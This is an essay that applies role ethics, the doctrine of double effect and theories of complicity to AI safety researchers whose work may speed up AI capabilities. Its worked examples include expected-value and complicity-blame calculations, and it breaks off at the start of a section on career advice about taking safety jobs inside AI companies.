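Collins distinguishes what other people demand of an employee from what follows from the fundamental purpose of the employee's role, and suggests that the role itself may require resisting some of those demands. If a bank tells a new financial adviser to steer customers into high-risk investments to pass probation, challenging the instruction is part of his job, because his role exists to give sound advice. An AI company that asks its safety staff for "safer, more capable" models, as one OpenAI posting does, may be making such a demand. But Collins derives a role's purpose from the organisation's, and people disagree about what an AI company is for. Building very powerful AI is part of the purpose if the company exists to build it safely, but if the company exists to make sure that the arrival of such AI goes well, safety staff may have to argue for building it later.

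On either reading, a safety role raises the standard of care. Moreau's example is an army officer, who acquires heightened obligations for the safety of the soldiers under her command. A passer-by has to avoid endangering them, while the officer has to look for dangers and plan against them. A safety researcher is in a similar position because the company hired her for her understanding of AI risk, and colleagues who know she is watching for danger may watch less carefully themselves. She should therefore estimate the capability gain before she starts, tell whoever can delay the release, and prefer a method with less spillover where one exists. She would be failing at her job if she did none of this, whereas a product engineer might be careless.

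The legal ethicist Bradley Wendel wants something similar from lawyers. According to Ethics Unwrapped's summary of his 2024 book *Canceling Lawyers*, he thinks that even lawyers who acted rightly need a better reply to criticism than "this is what lawyers do". In his view, they owe their critics an explanation of the good their role does, and they should feel regret about the people it hurts. Moreau adds that a duty which gives way to a stronger one can leave a remainder, something the person still ought to do for those she let down. If a researcher's technique was worth developing even though it sped up AI progress, the remainder might be to spend the next year on a problem that the faster timetable has made more urgent.

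Holding a safety researcher to a higher standard of care than the engineer beside her, who isn't trying to reduce the danger, doesn't by itself make her more to blame. The standard sets how much she has to foresee and prevent, and whether she is to blame depends on whether she met it. A lifeguard who watched the water properly isn't at fault when a swimmer drowns out of reach, even though he was expected to watch and the sunbathers weren't. A safety researcher who checked whether her work would accelerate capabilities, reported what she found and chose the less damaging method has a good answer to her critics, and so would someone on the product team who did the same.

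## Intended ends and foreseen side effects

A researcher who accepts that her job gives her no special permission can still appeal to what she intended. She was trying to make AI safer, and although she could see that her technique might also bring powerful AI closer, that wasn't her aim and she would gladly have avoided it. Her appeal relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm intentionally would not be.

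### The four conditions

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, usually gets the credit for the idea. He thought that a private person may never set out to kill, yet that someone may fight off an attacker with a blow that turns out to be fatal. An act of self-defence, he said, can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and the defender need intend only the first. Using more force than necessary makes the act wrong again. Later Catholic writers developed this into a set of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives in two traditional versions. Put plainly, someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect when:

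1. the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
2. she intends the good effect and only permits the bad one;
3. the bad effect isn't the means of producing the good one;
4. the good effect matters enough to compensate for the bad one.

The standard example involves two bomber pilots. In the version in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009), both pilots are fighting for a just cause, and each bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrender, and he aims at the facility because that makes a big enough explosion. The deaths and the military result are the same. According to the doctrine, the tactical bomber acts permissibly if the facility is important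 enough, while the terror bomber fails the second and third conditions because his plan works through the children's deaths.

Meeting the second condition alone isn't enough. The encyclopedia points out that a doctor couldn't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he only meant to stop the pain. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee harming others must also accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small.

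### A finding that others use, and a technique that pays

In her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Suzanne Uniacke describes a way to tell a side effect from a means. A driver whose brakes have failed swerves to avoid some children and heads towards a pedestrian. If the pedestrian escapes, the driver has still done everything she set out to do, so the danger to him was a side effect.

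Suppose an interpretability researcher publishes an account of how language models keep track of facts that they don't mention in their answers. She wants to help auditors catch models that are concealing something. A year later, a university group uses her account to design a more capable model, much as Fu and colleagues used the work on induction heads. Publishing an explanation is harmless in itself. If nobody had built anything with it, the auditors would still have had their tool, which was all she wanted. Her act passes the first three conditions, so whether it was justified depends on how much the auditors gained and how much it sped up AI progress.

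That holds only if her plan was as described. If she hoped that a large capabilities team would adopt the finding, because this would build her reputation and get her group more chips, then she was seeking its adoption too.

Suppose an alignment researcher develops a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Part of the safety benefit is direct, because the model does fewer things that nobody wanted. She also plans for the better model to sell, so that the company can spend some of the income on safety research. Say it brings in $100 million, of which $10 million goes to safety research and most of the rest to chips. This plan would fail if the model were no more useful to customers. She needs a more capable system to reach the market sooner, so a small acceleration of AI is part of her means of funding safety research.

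The chips the company buys are harder to classify. Her plan would work just as well if the company bought none, so the acceleration they cause looks like a side effect. But if she is also counting on next year's safety budget, she may need the company to train a larger model to keep its customers, and then the chips are part of her plan.

The third condition therefore limits which benefits she can count. She can weigh the model's better behaviour against the speed-up, because that benefit doesn't depend on sales. If she also counts the research that sales will pay for, she can no longer call the speed-up a side effect. If the better behaviour is enough to justify the speed-up, she can defend her work under the doctrine. But if she needs the promised research to justify it, she is using acceleration as a means to a good result, and she has to defend the acceleration as something she chose.

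Some people openly defend advancing capabilities as a means to safety. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses deliberately making AI systems better at conceptual reasoning, with philosophy as the main example, so that they can help prevent catastrophes. It also gives the objection that the bottlenecks in alignment are often bottlenecks in capabilities too. People pursuing this strategy can't say that the gain in capabilities was unintended. Their position is closer to that of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation because the patient will otherwise die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surgeon does intend to impose a risk, and this is justified because the risk is lower than the one the patient already faced. Unlike most surgical patients, though, most of the people exposed to the risks of AI can't be asked for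 their consent first.

### The employee, the role and the company

The intention that matters in the doctrine is that of the person who acts. A safety role has a stated purpose, and the company has its reasons for paying for it, but the employee may be trying to do something else. For example, a job description might give the purpose as reducing harmful errors, while the company funds the post because fewer errors will win it contracts with hospitals, and the researcher who takes the job mostly wants to work with large models and be promoted. She can't meet the second condition by pointing to the job description, since she never adopted its purpose as her own. An engineer on the product team who worked late on the same errors because they frightened him could meet it without a safety title.

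Perhaps more often, the employee shares the role's aim of making the model safer, while the company also wants the model to sell. The company's commercial aim doesn't become hers just because she knows about it. In a parallel case from McMahan, a commander has to choose between an incompetent pilot with good intentions and an excellent one who would drop the bomb to spread terror. McMahan thinks the excellent pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him, because the pilot is responsible for his own intentions.

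The company's aims still matter because they help her predict what will happen to her work. If the company approved her project for the hospital contracts, she should expect it to market the result aggressively and lose interest in versions that don't help sales. Her estimate of the side effects has to include this. Her own proposal may also change what she intends. If she wins approval by promising revenue, she has given herself a reason to deliver it, and she may then drop a safer variant because it won't sell. The role's stated purpose can stay the same throughout, so it is poor evidence of anyone's intention.

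### Whether intention affects what is permissible

Many philosophers reject the doctrine of double effect. McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, thinks its critics have probably made it a minority position. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he saw younger philosophers dismiss it in a footnote.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb the facility. It would be very odd to reply that this depends on whether he would be aiming at the building or at the children, as if he had to examine his own mind to find out. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon makes the same point with a prime minister whose commander proposes a raid on a munitions plant. She would ask about the plant and the expected deaths, not about the commander's intentions. Thomson suspects that people confuse whether an act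 is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad. If a doctor who hates her patient gives him the painkiller he needs and enjoys the thought that it will kill him, that is a serious fault in her, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for another doctor.

Scanlon explains that intention seemed to matter because people confused two uses of moral principles: deciding what to do, and judging afterwards how somebody decided. A decision depends on the reasons for and against the act. The laws and customs of war allow deadly force only against military objectives, and frightening civilians isn't one, so the terror raid has no justification, whoever flies it. Afterwards, we can say that the terror bomber reasoned badly because he treated the children's deaths as a benefit, but his bad reasoning didn't make the raid wrong.

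On this view, the safety researcher's intention can't justify her work. Whether she may release the technique depends on its effects and the reasons in favour of releasing it, and those would be the same for a colleague who only wanted a bonus. Her intention does matter to whether a critic is right to call her a cynic.

McMahan replies that nobody has to look inward. The terror bomber already knows why he wants to drop the bombs. He may be asking whether he can do it for that reason, and McMahan's answer is that he can't. McMahan also argues that Thomson's side relies on a similar distinction, since most of its members think killing someone is worse than letting him die. Suppose you may let a murderer kill a stranger because stopping him would break several of your bones. You still may not shoot the stranger yourself a moment earlier so that surgeons can use his organs, although he would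 die at about the same time either way. If your relation to his death can matter when nothing changes for him, it is harder to rule out that your intention could matter too.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics of the doctrine of double effect misunderstand the role of intention in it, and answers them by distinguishing types of act from particular instances. A company's review committee might use a similar distinction to ask whether releasing a technique can be justified with acceleration as only a side effect, without asking what the researcher privately hoped for.

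The reply that appeals to cases is weaker. Moschella, who defends the doctrine, reports the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's objection that the usual pairs of examples differ in more than intention, and that he sees no moral difference when he holds everything else constant. The example of the two companies that produced identical models under different job titles also holds everything else constant, and it is hard to find a difference between them that would matter to anyone outside the companies.

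Even if the doctrine's defenders are right, the doctrine helps the researcher less than she may expect. McMahan observes that most people have thought a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but that few have thought a good intention can make an act permissible if it would be wrong with a neutral one. So her good intention only protects her from the criticism that she was using the speed-up to get what she wanted.

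Scanlon does give intention a smaller role. It is wrong to let a friend describe her election strategy to you if you secretly plan to run against her, because she is telling you only on the assumption that you have no such plan. Safety researchers benefit from a similar assumption. If people at other organisations share unpublished results with a researcher because they think she works on safety, and she plans to use the results to improve a product, she wrongs those people even if the product turns out well.

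Intention also helps predict what someone will do next. According to *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, a person causes both the intended and the foreseen effects of her action but seeks only the intended ones. A terror bomber who intends to destroy a hospital has a reason to return if it survives. The same difference matters to a manager choosing which of two researchers should run a project. A researcher who needs her technique to sell has a reason to keep adjusting it until it does, while one who only foresaw the sales can stop when the model is safe enough.

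### Where the means ends

The doctrine also faces what philosophers call the problem of closeness. A terror bomber could say that he only needs the enemy to believe the children are dead until the war ends, so their actual deaths are a side effect of making them look dead. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) discusses this "sophisticated" bomber. If his argument works, almost anyone can call a harm unintended by describing the plan in fine enough detail.

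The alignment researcher with the longer plan can make the same argument. She may say that she needs the model to sell, but doesn't need anyone to have less time to prepare for powerful AI. Her plan would work just as well if rivals ignored her technique and the company didn't buy the chips. This is true, and on a strict reading of what she intends, most of the harm counts as a side effect again.

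Delaney, in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, thinks the ordinary concept of intention is firm enough for people to apply the doctrine fairly consistently. Most of us would say that a man who blows up a ward full of children to frighten their parents intends to kill them, whatever he tells himself. The concept applies less clearly to selling a product that, through other people's decisions, shortens the time before a dangerous technology arrives. The sale is further removed from the harm than the explosion is from the deaths, and other people could prevent the harm at several points in between.

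Warren Quinn proposed replacing the distinction. He thought extra justification was needed for deliberately involving people in a plan that works by their involvement and harms them as a result, even when the harm itself is no use to anyone. The sophisticated bomber needs that justification, because the plan requires the children to be there. The alignment researcher mostly doesn't. Her plan involves customers, who get a better product, but it doesn't use the wider public whom powerful AI might endanger. They would be at the same risk if they had never heard of her company.

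I think most readers would agree that Quinn's version fits her case better than the strict one, because speeding up AI by a few days is a risk spread over everyone rather than an attack on anyone.

If that is right, the traditional third condition is too strict about her income. She may count the research it pays for as a benefit, as long as she also counts all of the acceleration that comes with it.

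Whether people call a result intended or a side effect also depends on their sympathies. The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe found that we are readier to say someone brought about a result intentionally when we disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley. If someone diverts it onto a workman to save five people, his death sounds like a side effect. If someone diverts it onto him to spare a rare wildflower, his death sounds intended, although hitting him is no more useful to the plan than in the first case. A critic who already thinks AI companies are reckless will tend to see the speed-up as part of the researcher's plan, while the researcher's colleagues will tend to see it as a side effect of good work. Asking what would have happened to the researcher's plan without the speed-up partly corrects for this, because the answer depends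 less on whose side one is on.

### Due care when the effects are uncertain

The tactical bomber knows roughly how many people will die, whereas a safety researcher doesn't know whether anyone will use her finding, and anyone who does will have chosen to. Uniacke thinks these differences make research that others can misuse an atypical case of double effect, but she doesn't think they excuse the researcher. In her account, you have to answer for what another person does if you could reasonably foresee it and you supplied the means or the opportunity. Someone who becomes a bartender can foresee that, however careful he is, a customer will one day drive home drunk. He has to take that risk into account, and he has a stronger duty than a passer-by to try to prevent it.

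A researcher who publishes a training method meets both of Uniacke's conditions if capabilities teams are plainly looking for such a method. What a researcher can foresee also changes over time. When Anthropic's researchers described induction heads in 2022, they had few examples of interpretability leading to better architectures. Anyone publishing a similar finding now can look to the H3 case.

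McMahan distinguishes whether an act is permissible given what the person believes, given the evidence available to her, and given the facts. The developers of RLHF could foresee a more useful model but not the scale of ChatGPT's success, so their work might be wrong given the facts but permissible given the evidence. A researcher who never considered the effect on capabilities may have acted well given her beliefs, but she can't take credit for beliefs she didn't check. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* calls a scientist negligent if she doesn't think about plausible unintended effects, and reckless if she recognises them and does nothing. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) likewise holds companies responsible for the reasonably foreseeable military uses of AI they built for civilians.

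Judging proportion under uncertainty takes some arithmetic, however rough. Thomas Douglas, in another chapter of the volume that Rappert and Selgelid edited, describes the usual method, which is to list the possible outcomes of each option, give each a value and a probability, and add up the products. He suggests that someone who thinks intention matters could give intended harms extra weight. For a safety technique, this comes to

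net benefit = B − w × p × T,

where B is the safety gain, expressed as the days of preparation it is worth, p is the probability that the technique speeds up AI, T is the number of days it would then cost, and w is the weight for intention, which is 1 for a side effect.

Suppose that publishing the full method is worth five days of preparation and has a 30% chance of bringing powerful AI ten days closer. The expected harm is three days, which leaves a net benefit of two. If the speed-up is part of her means, publishing does more harm than good only when w is above 5/3, meaning she thinks an intended day of acceleration is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a foreseen one. Now suppose she could share the method only with other safety teams. That might be worth four days of preparation and cut the chance of a speed-up to 10%, for a net benefit of three days. Even if full publication does more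 good than harm, sharing with safety teams does less harm, so under Walzer's requirement she should choose it and give up the extra day of preparation.

Real estimates would be much shakier. Even after ChatGPT's release, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates about it differed severalfold. Douglas also mentions that people who do the calculation themselves may be biased, and a researcher who wants to publish has an obvious bias. The numbers are useful mainly because they show which guess the decision depends on.

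The Catholic tradition judges proportion less numerically, by how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. For safety research, dependence matters most because it includes replaceability. If someone else would have done the same work anyway, the researcher adds less to the safety benefit as well as to the speed-up.

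Researchers can also be too cautious. Philosophers long illustrated double effect with doctors who give dying patients opioids for pain, foreseeing that the drugs will hasten death. According to the encyclopedia, palliative care specialists agree that opioids rarely hasten death when used properly, and the belief that they do may have led doctors to leave patients in pain. A safety researcher who withholds every finding because a capabilities team might conceivably use it could make a similar mistake.

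### What to check before starting

Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that researchers' intentions account for only a small part of their responsibility, because much of the risk arises as other people circulate and reuse the work. Researchers can address that risk only before they publish, since nobody can take back a published method.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) offers a model for this by including a section on possible side effects with every research direction it proposes. These sections describe possible effects without predicting them, so a researcher can write one before she has results. She could start by writing a few sentences on how the project is supposed to reduce risk, then cross out any step in which the model becomes more useful or the company richer. If no steps remain, acceleration is her means of reducing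 risk, and she should defend the project on that basis.

Next the researcher needs to know who else would want her result. She can read capabilities researchers' published complaints, which is safer than asking them directly because a good question can reveal her idea. Hendrycks and Mazeika want the gain in general capabilities reported next to the gain in safety, so she has to choose capability tests and record the model's scores on them before she changes anything. If her case depends on the company spending the income on safety, she should find out how it spent its last increase in revenue.

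She should also decide early what she would do with an awkward result. For example, she might decide that if coding ability jumps by ten points, she will share the method only with other safety teams. That is easier to commit to in March than in October, when she has a finished paper and a conference deadline. She should give the threshold to a colleague who has no stake in the paper.

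## How far a safety employee shares responsibility for what the company does

Suppose the executives at the alignment researcher's company, afraid of losing customers to a rival, wrongly train and release more capable models faster than anyone can make them safe. She didn't make that decision and may have argued against it, but her technique went into the models. Even if she meant well and took due care over her own project, a critic can charge her with complicity, which is responsibility that comes from contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

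### Committing a wrong and contributing to one

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) gives a detailed account of how much blame such a contribution deserves. In their précis of the book (2017), they separate complicity from two kinds of involvement that people confuse with it. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. Other people are connected with a wrong but contribute nothing to it, as may happen when somebody pardons a crime that is wholly in the past. A complicit person doesn't commit the wrong, but she does something that helps to cause it, or could have.

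At the AI company, the executives who set the schedule are co-principals in the race, and the researcher is a contributor. An employee who learns that a team skipped its safety tests and says nothing also contributes if the managers were counting on her silence, but not if nobody would have listened to her. The same person can be a contributor to one wrong and a co-principal in another. If the researcher helps write an announcement that exaggerates how well the company tested its model, she is a co-principal in misleading the public, however small her part in the race.

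Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. A person meets it if she voluntarily contributes to a wrong and knows, or could and should have known, that her act contributes and that the other person's act is wrong. She doesn't have to want the wrong to succeed, so the researcher can't escape the charge by showing that she foresaw the race but didn't intend it. On their view she has "a case to answer", though she may have a perfectly good answer.

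### Four factors

Above that threshold, the amount of blame depends on four factors. One, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is, which is separate from how much the main wrongdoer is to blame. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim's act is worse than Sam's threat, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. A chief executive might have a partial excuse for racing, such as pressure from investors or a sincere belief that the rival is more dangerous. Such an excuse doesn't make the race less bad, and an employee who doesn't share the belief can't use it as an excuse.

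The responsibility factor covers how voluntarily a person acted, whether she knew she was contributing, and whether she knew the main act was wrong. If any of these is completely absent, she bears no blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. An engineer whose boss threatens to fire him has less of an excuse than the teller, because refusing would not endanger his life. Safety staff score high on this factor because they can rarely plead ignorance or compulsion.

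The contribution factor depends on how central the contribution was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the person helped with the planning. Publishing a training method is hard to reverse, while an evaluator can withdraw a mistaken report before the launch. Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that turn out to be unnecessary. A second sniper, posted in case the first one misses, contributes to an assassination even if the first shot kills. So if someone else might have developed the researcher's technique anyway, her contribution is smaller but not zero.

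The last factor is shared purpose, meaning how far the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, puts the factors together as

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP),

where CB is the blame for complicity, RF is responsibility, BF is badness, CF is contribution and SP is shared purpose. The result is blame "pro tanto", which means before anybody counts the good that the act did. Responsibility multiplies both terms, so a person who isn't responsible has no blame at all. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame through the first term.

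### An engineer, a researcher and an evaluator

The values below are invented. RF and CF run from 0 to 1, and BF and SP from 0 to 10. The race is equally bad whoever contributes to it, so BF is 8 for all three employees. The pretraining engineer makes larger models possible and is keen to beat the rival. The RLHF researcher makes the models more useful, and the risk evaluator tests finished models for dangerous abilities, but both would prefer the company to slow down.

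| Employee | RF | BF | CF | SP | RF × BF × CF | RF × SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | 0.8 | 8 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.92 | 3.2 | 5.12 |
| RLHF researcher | 1 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Risk evaluator | 1 | 8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Shared purpose accounts for 3.2 points of the 3.52-point difference between the engineer and the researcher. The researcher and the evaluator differ only in how much they contribute. The three differ little in responsibility, and where they do, the safety staff bear more because they know more about the danger.

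The formula has no term for job title, and small changes in the story can reverse the ranking. An engineer who dislikes the race and only wants to work on interesting problems might have an SP of 0, which would make his blame 1.92, close to the researcher's. If the researcher is counting on sales to pay for her next project, her SP might be 2, which raises her blame to 3.6. The evaluator's ranking is the least secure. If the company can't launch without her approval, and she approves a model that she thinks nobody has tested properly, her contribution is both necessary and close to the harm. With a CF of 0.4, her blame is 3.2, twice the researcher's original figure.

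The totals also depend on how heavily one weighs purpose. If SP ran only from 0 to 1, the engineer's would be 0.4 and his blame 2.24. That would be only 0.64 more than the researcher's, and only half of the difference would come from purpose. The formula doesn't determine the right scale. It also doesn't multiply SP by BF, so wanting a trivial wrong to succeed adds as much blame as wanting a terrible one, unless one builds the badness into SP. The formula is more useful for identifying which factor two people disagree about than for giving anyone a score. A critic who calls the researcher complicit may mean that she helped a great deal, or that she secretly wants her company to win, and the researcher would need different evidence to answer each charge.

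### Kutz and the joint project

On this account, an employee who makes almost no difference and doesn't want the race is almost blameless. In a company with thousands of staff, that could describe nearly everyone below the executives. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks this excuses too many people. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that no single airman had a noticeable effect on the number of deaths. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes his view that an airman still has a connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. There would be something wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what happened because his own plane made no difference.

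Kutz therefore holds a person accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains the idea with a picnic. One friend buys the wine and another the cheese. Neither purchase is a picnic, but each friend can say "we had a picnic", because each bought something as a part of it. On this view, people who intentionally take part in a group's wrongdoing are accountable for what the group does, not only for their own contributions.

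Kutz's principle requires intentional participation in a joint wrong, though people sometimes take it to require only knowledge of the wrong. Lawson (2013) proposes widening it to everyone who participates knowingly. The difference matters less than it seems to, because Kutz finds intentional participation in people who would deny it. One is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts some of them in land mines. He doubts the company's aims but keeps working with it, and Kutz considers this enough to make him an intentional participant. Another is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department for technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

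Others want to keep the causal requirement. In *Complicity and causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that a person must make a difference to a wrong to be an accomplice to it. Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz blurs participating in a project, which a person does from inside it, with contributing to it, which she can do from outside. Someone can give a Boy Scout money for his troop's project without joining the troop, and the United States can lend Britain ships for Britain's war against Germany without joining the war.

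An outside laboratory that tests a company's models is separate from the company, much as the donor is separate from the troop. The alignment researcher is not separate from the models in this way, because her technique is part of them. Neither is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. People in such jobs share the project of building the company's models, and they would have nothing to work on if that project failed.

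A safety employee can join in building a model and still oppose the speed at which her employer builds it, just as a member of a mountain rescue team can think the leader drives too fast. For Kutz, it would matter whether she acts on that opposition. If she hurries her own work to meet a launch date she considers reckless, she is taking part in the race as well as in building the model. If she asks for a delay and prepares the tests that would need the extra time, it is much harder to say that the race is her project. If her work speeds things up by only a few days, as Christiano guessed his own work on RLHF did, that counts in her favour for Lepora and Goodin, but not for Kutz if she is taking part.

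Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology. He expects Miriam to be unable to believe her own excuse, but some people deceive themselves comfortably. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether a person's description of her job can be true, given the institution she works in. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the death camps. Morgen took personal risks to prosecute camp officers for embezzlement and for killings outside official orders, and he arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz. He thought of himself as a judge serving justice. But an SS court couldn't have justice as its standard, and Heinrich Himmler allowed Morgen's most prominent trial in order to deter corruption among camp commandants. Pauer-Studer considers Morgen complicit, although he wanted no part in the murders.

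One can use this test without thinking that AI companies resemble the SS. A risk evaluator may say that her job reduces risk. If her company launches every model on schedule whatever she finds, and publishes her reports as proof of its caution, her description is false, even if she sincerely believes it. If her findings sometimes delay a launch or change a safeguard, it can be true. Pauer-Studer doesn't think that simply holding a post in a bad organisation makes someone complicit, since a person may stay to work against it.

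### Doctors who treat torture victims

The closest parallel in the literature is a doctor in a prison where officials torture people. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011) describes a prisoner whom interrogators have beaten badly. He may die without expert treatment, but if he recovers, the doctor expects them to torture him again. Treating him would help the torturers, but refusing would mean abandoning a patient. Lepora and Millum argue that treating him is sometimes right, even though it makes her complicit. The conclusion was controversial. Yee reports that the journal's editor, Greg Kaebnick, made clear that publishing the articles didn't mean he thought they were right.

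Lepora and Millum argue that complicity counts against an act but that other reasons can outweigh it. They cite Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German war effort and who used his standing with the Nazis to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers. He couldn't have saved them if he had refused all complicity. Lepora and Millum ask the doctor to weigh the consequences, the prisoner's wishes and the degree of her complicity, which depends on how much she helps the torturers and how far she shares their intentions. Some consequences, such as a promotion for the doctor, can't justify her complicity, though a credible threat to her life might excuse her.

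Only the prisoner can decide whether he would rather live and face more torture or risk death now, so the doctor should ask him. If he asks for treatment, she should treat him because he asked, not because the torturers did. Both motives lead her to act the same way until the prisoner refuses treatment that the torturers want him to have. A doctor acting for the prisoner then stops, but one who says she was "just doing my job" carries on, because pleasing her superiors is how she gets paid. She therefore does intend to help them, and Lepora and Millum think this is why her defence sounds fake.

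An employee can ask herself the same question. When safety and sales require the same work, she can't easily tell which one she is working for. She finds out when the company wants a feature that makes the model more popular but less safe, or when she wants a safeguard that customers will dislike.

The doctor should also give no more help than the treatment requires. Suppose the torturers want a certificate of the prisoner's health, and he will be in danger if they don't know about his weak heart. If he wants to live, she should mention the heart and leave out anything else they could use, such as a fear of death. Lepora and Millum compare two psychologists who write truthful notes that interrogators will read. One records a prisoner's extreme fear of spiders and the other records only an anxiety disorder, so the first helps the interrogators much more. Similarly, a safety researcher can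 give the product team a filter that blocks dangerous requests without giving them her notes on improving the model's planning.

Lepora and Millum add that the doctor can make up for some of her complicity by secretly collecting evidence for investigators. In *Military Doctors and Deaths by Torture*, Miles describes a British tribunal that took away the licence of a military doctor who treated Baha Mousa, a badly injured prisoner, without reporting the abuse or protecting the other detainees. The doctor's presence was defensible only if he used it to do those things. A safety employee usually has less to report, but she too would weaken her case for staying if she watched her company break its safety commitments and told nobody who could act.

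The comparison helps the researcher less than she might hope, because the doctor treats a particular man who can say whether he wants treatment. Powerful AI might harm almost anyone, and the researcher can't ask all of them whether they want her help. Lepora and Millum allowed a doctor to treat an unconscious prisoner in what she presumes to be his medical interest. In a later reply to critics, Lepora and Goodin (2016) were more doubtful about treating a torture victim without his consent. A doctor acting without consent usually relies on the family's advice, the patient's best interests or what most patients would want, but they argue that none of these is available during torture. Voters and legislators can object to what an AI company is doing because it operates in public, but if they don't object, that doesn't mean they have asked for its help.

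The evidence of benefit also differs. Lepora and Millum tell doctors not to neglect an injured man for the sake of a boycott whose benefits are speculative. The doctor can see the wound she is treating, but the benefit of much safety research is also speculative, since it may protect people from systems that don't exist yet. A researcher doing such work can't claim, as the doctor can, to be weighing a certain good against an uncertain harm. She also applied for her job, and it may make her rich, whereas the doctors Lepora and Millum defend did not create the bad circumstances in which they are trying to help patients.

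The comparison is unfair to the researcher in one respect. Lepora and Millum assume that the torture is wrong and brings no social benefit, whereas people disagree about whether speeding up AI is a harm. She can therefore deny that there is any main wrong for her to be complicit in. But she would then be defending the AI race itself, and could no longer defend herself by saying that she only works on safety.

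Lepora and Millum also argue that a doctor's role doesn't settle the matter. Her profession requires her to serve her patients and to have nothing to do with torture, and she can't do both in a prison where patients are tortured. A safety employee faces a similar conflict between making the company's models safe and not hastening the danger from AI. Lepora and Millum would keep the profession's flat ban on complicity in torture as a public condemnation, but judge individual doctors case by case. A critic of AI companies could likewise discourage people from joining while accepting that a particular researcher was right to stay.

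### Dirty hands, inside and outside

Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. In a 1973 article, Walzer imagined a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where his group has hidden bombs. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order and would still be guilty of wrongdoing. An AI ethicist who thinks technology companies are doing harm has a milder version of the problem. She can join a company and use its power to change it, or criticise it from outside.

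An ethicist inside the company can talk to the people who decide, but she may also help it sell its products and look responsible, and she may drift towards the small problems it is willing to fix. Outside, she keeps her independence but may have no influence. She may not be entirely free of complicity there either, since technology companies fund a good deal of university research. One ethicist who joins may do some good, but if every ethicist joins, nobody is left whose criticism the public can trust.

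Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. A year later she founded an independent research institute. Her case suggests that employees of an AI company can ask what would happen if they published their most serious criticism of it. If they would lose their jobs, they should give less weight to the influence they think they have, and outsiders should give less weight to their reassurances.

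Lepora and Goodin agree with Walzer that people can have something to answer for even when their compromise was justified. An aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. This may be right on balance, but Lepora and Goodin think the agency should admit that it is contributing to wrongdoing, instead of denying it "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure". Similarly, a safety researcher who is right to stay at her company should be able to say what her work has added to the AI race.

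A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would object that if the agency did the best thing open to it, it did nothing wrong, and guilt is only a useful habit that keeps people from compromising too easily. Walzer's claim that the politician is guilty is hard to defend against this objection. Lepora and Goodin's claim that there is a case to answer is easier to accept, because someone can have a case to answer without being guilty. Like the lawyers Wendel has in mind, the researcher owes her critics an explanation even if she decided rightly, including what she contributed, why she thought the good outweighed it, and what would make her leave.

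Taking responsibility may also require more than words. For the airmen who took part in bombing Dresden, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* lists regret, memory and self-examination, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. A researcher who has helped her company move faster could support laws that would slow the company and its rivals, even if they reduced the value of her shares.

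## The career advisers' case for taking safety jobs inside AI companies

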